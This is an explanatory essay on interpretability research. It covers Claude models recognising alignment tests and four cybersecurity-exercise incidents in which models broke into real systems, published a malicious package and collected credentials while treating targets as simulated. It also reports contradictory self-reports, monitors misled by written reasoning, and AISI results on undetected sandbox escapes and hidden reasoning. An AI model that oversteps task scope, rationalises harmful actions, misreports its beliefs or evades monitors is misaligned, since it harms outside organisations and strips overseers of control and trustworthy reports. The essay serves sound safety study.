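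Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, sees a wider pattern here. Sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but steering vectors and linear probes work better once researchers know which concept they are looking for. DeepMind's earlier results with probes for harmful intent also fit this pattern.

If the model noticed no tests, it could misbehave more or less often than the 8% figure suggests. The rate could be higher because the steering was only partly effective, so the model may still have recognised some tests and behaved well in them. It could be lower because steering strong enough to change what a model notices may also make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, and researchers need controls like BLOCK-EM's random latents to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude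 Sonnet 4.5*, doubts that test recognition explains most of the model's improvement, because the model did better even in tests that could easily have been ordinary situations in deployment.

Even so, this is good evidence for the prediction claim. Researchers looked inside a commercial model and exposed misbehaviour that the standard tests had missed, despite having a very incomplete understanding of how the model worked. But they had to start with the right suspicion, and they needed scenarios in which the model would misbehave once it stopped treating them as tests.

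Test recognition became a bigger problem with later models. Anthropic withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test suite covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested and had probably noticed at other times without saying so. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card includes another attempt to suppress test recognition, and an investigation of features that were active when the model left out concerning information. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

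*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how Anthropic used a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. These autoencoders turn an activation vector into a written description, and they revealed that the model recognized tests without saying so.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no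 internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | White-box findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a company's live database | Simulated | Weak signs of unstated doubt |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Weak signs of rationalising |
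| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and changed some | Real, but part of the exercise | None |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and collected passwords | Part of the exercise | None |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the worst. The model reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. It then spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that it could publish a malicious package there. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages for threats. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

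In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

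### What Anthropic knew beforehand

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to do it. Anthropic cites no warning from any model's internals. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

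That second gap would probably have limited white-box tools too, much as they failed in *AuditBench* on the model that flattered only Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated this kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rate under the original conditions may be lower. The behaviour was rare mainly because its circumstances were rare, so a developer who sampled ordinary transcripts would have learned almost nothing about how the model acted in them.

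In these incidents, Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse when it treated its surroundings as a simulation, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. This makes some sense, since a model is expected to behave well in a contrived moral dilemma but is allowed to attack anything inside a hacking exercise. Measuring how strongly a model represents "this is a test" is therefore not enough, by itself, to tell whether the model will behave better or worse.

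### What the internals added afterwards

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to study what a model represented about its surroundings. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The sentences themselves contained no such hedging. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text raised no doubts. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the description mentioned a real one.

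These descriptions may be weaker evidence than they seem. The checkout page was real and looked real, so the activations could contain that information without the model using it, a limitation that also applies to linear probes. Anthropic also doesn't give a figure for a run in which everything was simulated, which would make the 19% easier to interpret.

Anthropic then questioned copies of the model at different points in the transcript. In 103 of 2,430 answers where the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder repeatedly described it as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

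The evidence from the internal research model is even weaker. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not act against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalising in ten of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 of the 225 answers, it is weak, because at a rate of ten in 210, a set of 15 would contain no signs about half the time.

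Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It most trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these.

### Experiments on edited transcripts

The clearest findings came from experiments that required no access to activations. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real during the incident. The model could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, but the context had changed how it interpreted them.

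Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, then let it continue. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without the edit. Adding a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

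A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. This suggests that the model's own recent activity kept it going. For Opus 4.7, more evidence that its target was a real business made no difference, but a notice on the target's system forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%. In most of those runs, it only read data.

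Like swapping activations, these experiments change one factor and measure its effect. They also led to practical advice, such as repeating the limits of a task often. However, each began from a transcript of the failure, so they could explain the incidents but could not have predicted them.

Answers to follow-up questions were less dependable. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read. Some answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest.

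### Monitors and repairs

The incidents give Anthropic a practical reason to want monitors that read activations. One of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model if that model had not noticed and written down the harm it was causing.

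Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which include probes, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic tested, and would have stopped all three incidents. But Anthropic had switched them off for the exercises, which required hacking, because the classifiers detect hacking whether or not the model has permission to do it.

The repair also came from training data rather than from edits to the model's internals. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and earned rewards only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, but the company now considers that choice a mistake.

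In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

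Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. No one has located a mechanism to repair, so no one has tested the repair claim on these incidents.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

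The model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, an early version in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model's score of 3.1% is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Sonnet 4.5's 0%.

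Mythos 5.2's written reasoning may also reveal less, because, according to Lindsey, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

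The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 gives some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

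AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These figures measure the model's ability to escape when asked, so they don't show how often it would try unprompted.

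That ability matters because of an outside review published in October 2026, a month before the model's release. In August, Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

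If risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, there is less reason for confidence with each more capable model. Anthropic would then need evidence about what its models are inclined to do. Interpretability is meant to provide that evidence, but the white-box evidence from the incidents was too uncertain to rely on for this.

### Why two teams stopped aiming for complete explanations

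Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to measure what the first component did. Researchers also struggled to apply most techniques to large models acting over many steps and writing long chains of reasoning, the behaviour that had come to matter most.

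The team now picks a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then chooses a measurable task on current models as a stand-in for it. For instance, researchers who want to stop future models from behaving differently when tested might first try to stop a current model from recognizing tests. They begin with the simplest method, such as prompting or a linear probe, and develop something more complicated only if that fails. The team says it learned little from months of improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

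A stand-in task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep asking how a task might differ from the real goal. The 2026 incidents show how difficult this is, since none of Anthropic's many alignment tests resembled the situation in which its models did the most harm.

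Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking as they do more without writing it out. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

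This change led most directly to a set of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, based on tools that translate internal activity into text. They are meant to catch misaligned thinking that the model doesn't write down. Lindsey does not consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the autoencoder described as real something the model called simulated would have had 44 chances to catch the incident. That is enough chances that the monitor's usefulness would depend mainly on how often it raised the same alarm during harmless work. Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce fabricated descriptions, which could cause such false alarms. Anthropic's other defences, such as isolating test environments and blocking attempts to leave a sandbox, do not depend on interpreting a model's thoughts correctly.

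### The dispute over complete understanding

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complete explanations were never a realistic goal. A large model's abilities depend on an enormous number of weights, and there is no reason to expect that these could be compressed into an account short enough for people to understand. Scientists study other complex systems, such as the weather, without tracing every part. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns of activity across a network that correspond to concepts like honesty and using them to control the model. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was close to this approach.

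Nanda reached a similar view after years of trying. Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports, in a summary of an interview with Nanda, that the most ambitious version of interpretability research is "probably dead".

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse models, takes the opposing view. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows the program's whole state and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future models may differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Developers who understand why a method works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

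This second argument has some support. Anthropic's alignment tests worked until a model learned to recognize them, and the steering that made them work again could fail in the same way. However, this steering required only one pair of prompts and very little understanding.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from people's explanations and checks whether performance suffers. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao still sees rapid improvement. A circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each to explain one simple behaviour. The sparse models do something about as complicated with half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from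 those models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next goal would be a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

A commenter on Gao's post questions what full understanding could mean, arguing that nobody could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even someone who looks up only the details relevant to one question would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach.

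Another commenter defends the ambitious goal because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide its thoughts from the monitor. Someone who understood the whole mechanism could correct the problem at its source and might be harder to evade. Misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM, which offers some support for this worry but does not show that complete understanding is possible.

The most optimistic recent argument is that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose final layer seemed full of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata attributes their apparent polysemanticity to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it, not superposition. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100%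 of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model's neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder, and one obstacle to listing everything a model represents would largely disappear. The shared-cause claim would lose some support, because superposition would no longer explain why that network was hard to interpret. But a neuron that is easy to interpret on common inputs may still behave unexpectedly on rare ones, so researchers would have to check neurons for the gaps that Tian and colleagues found in clearly labelled autoencoder features.
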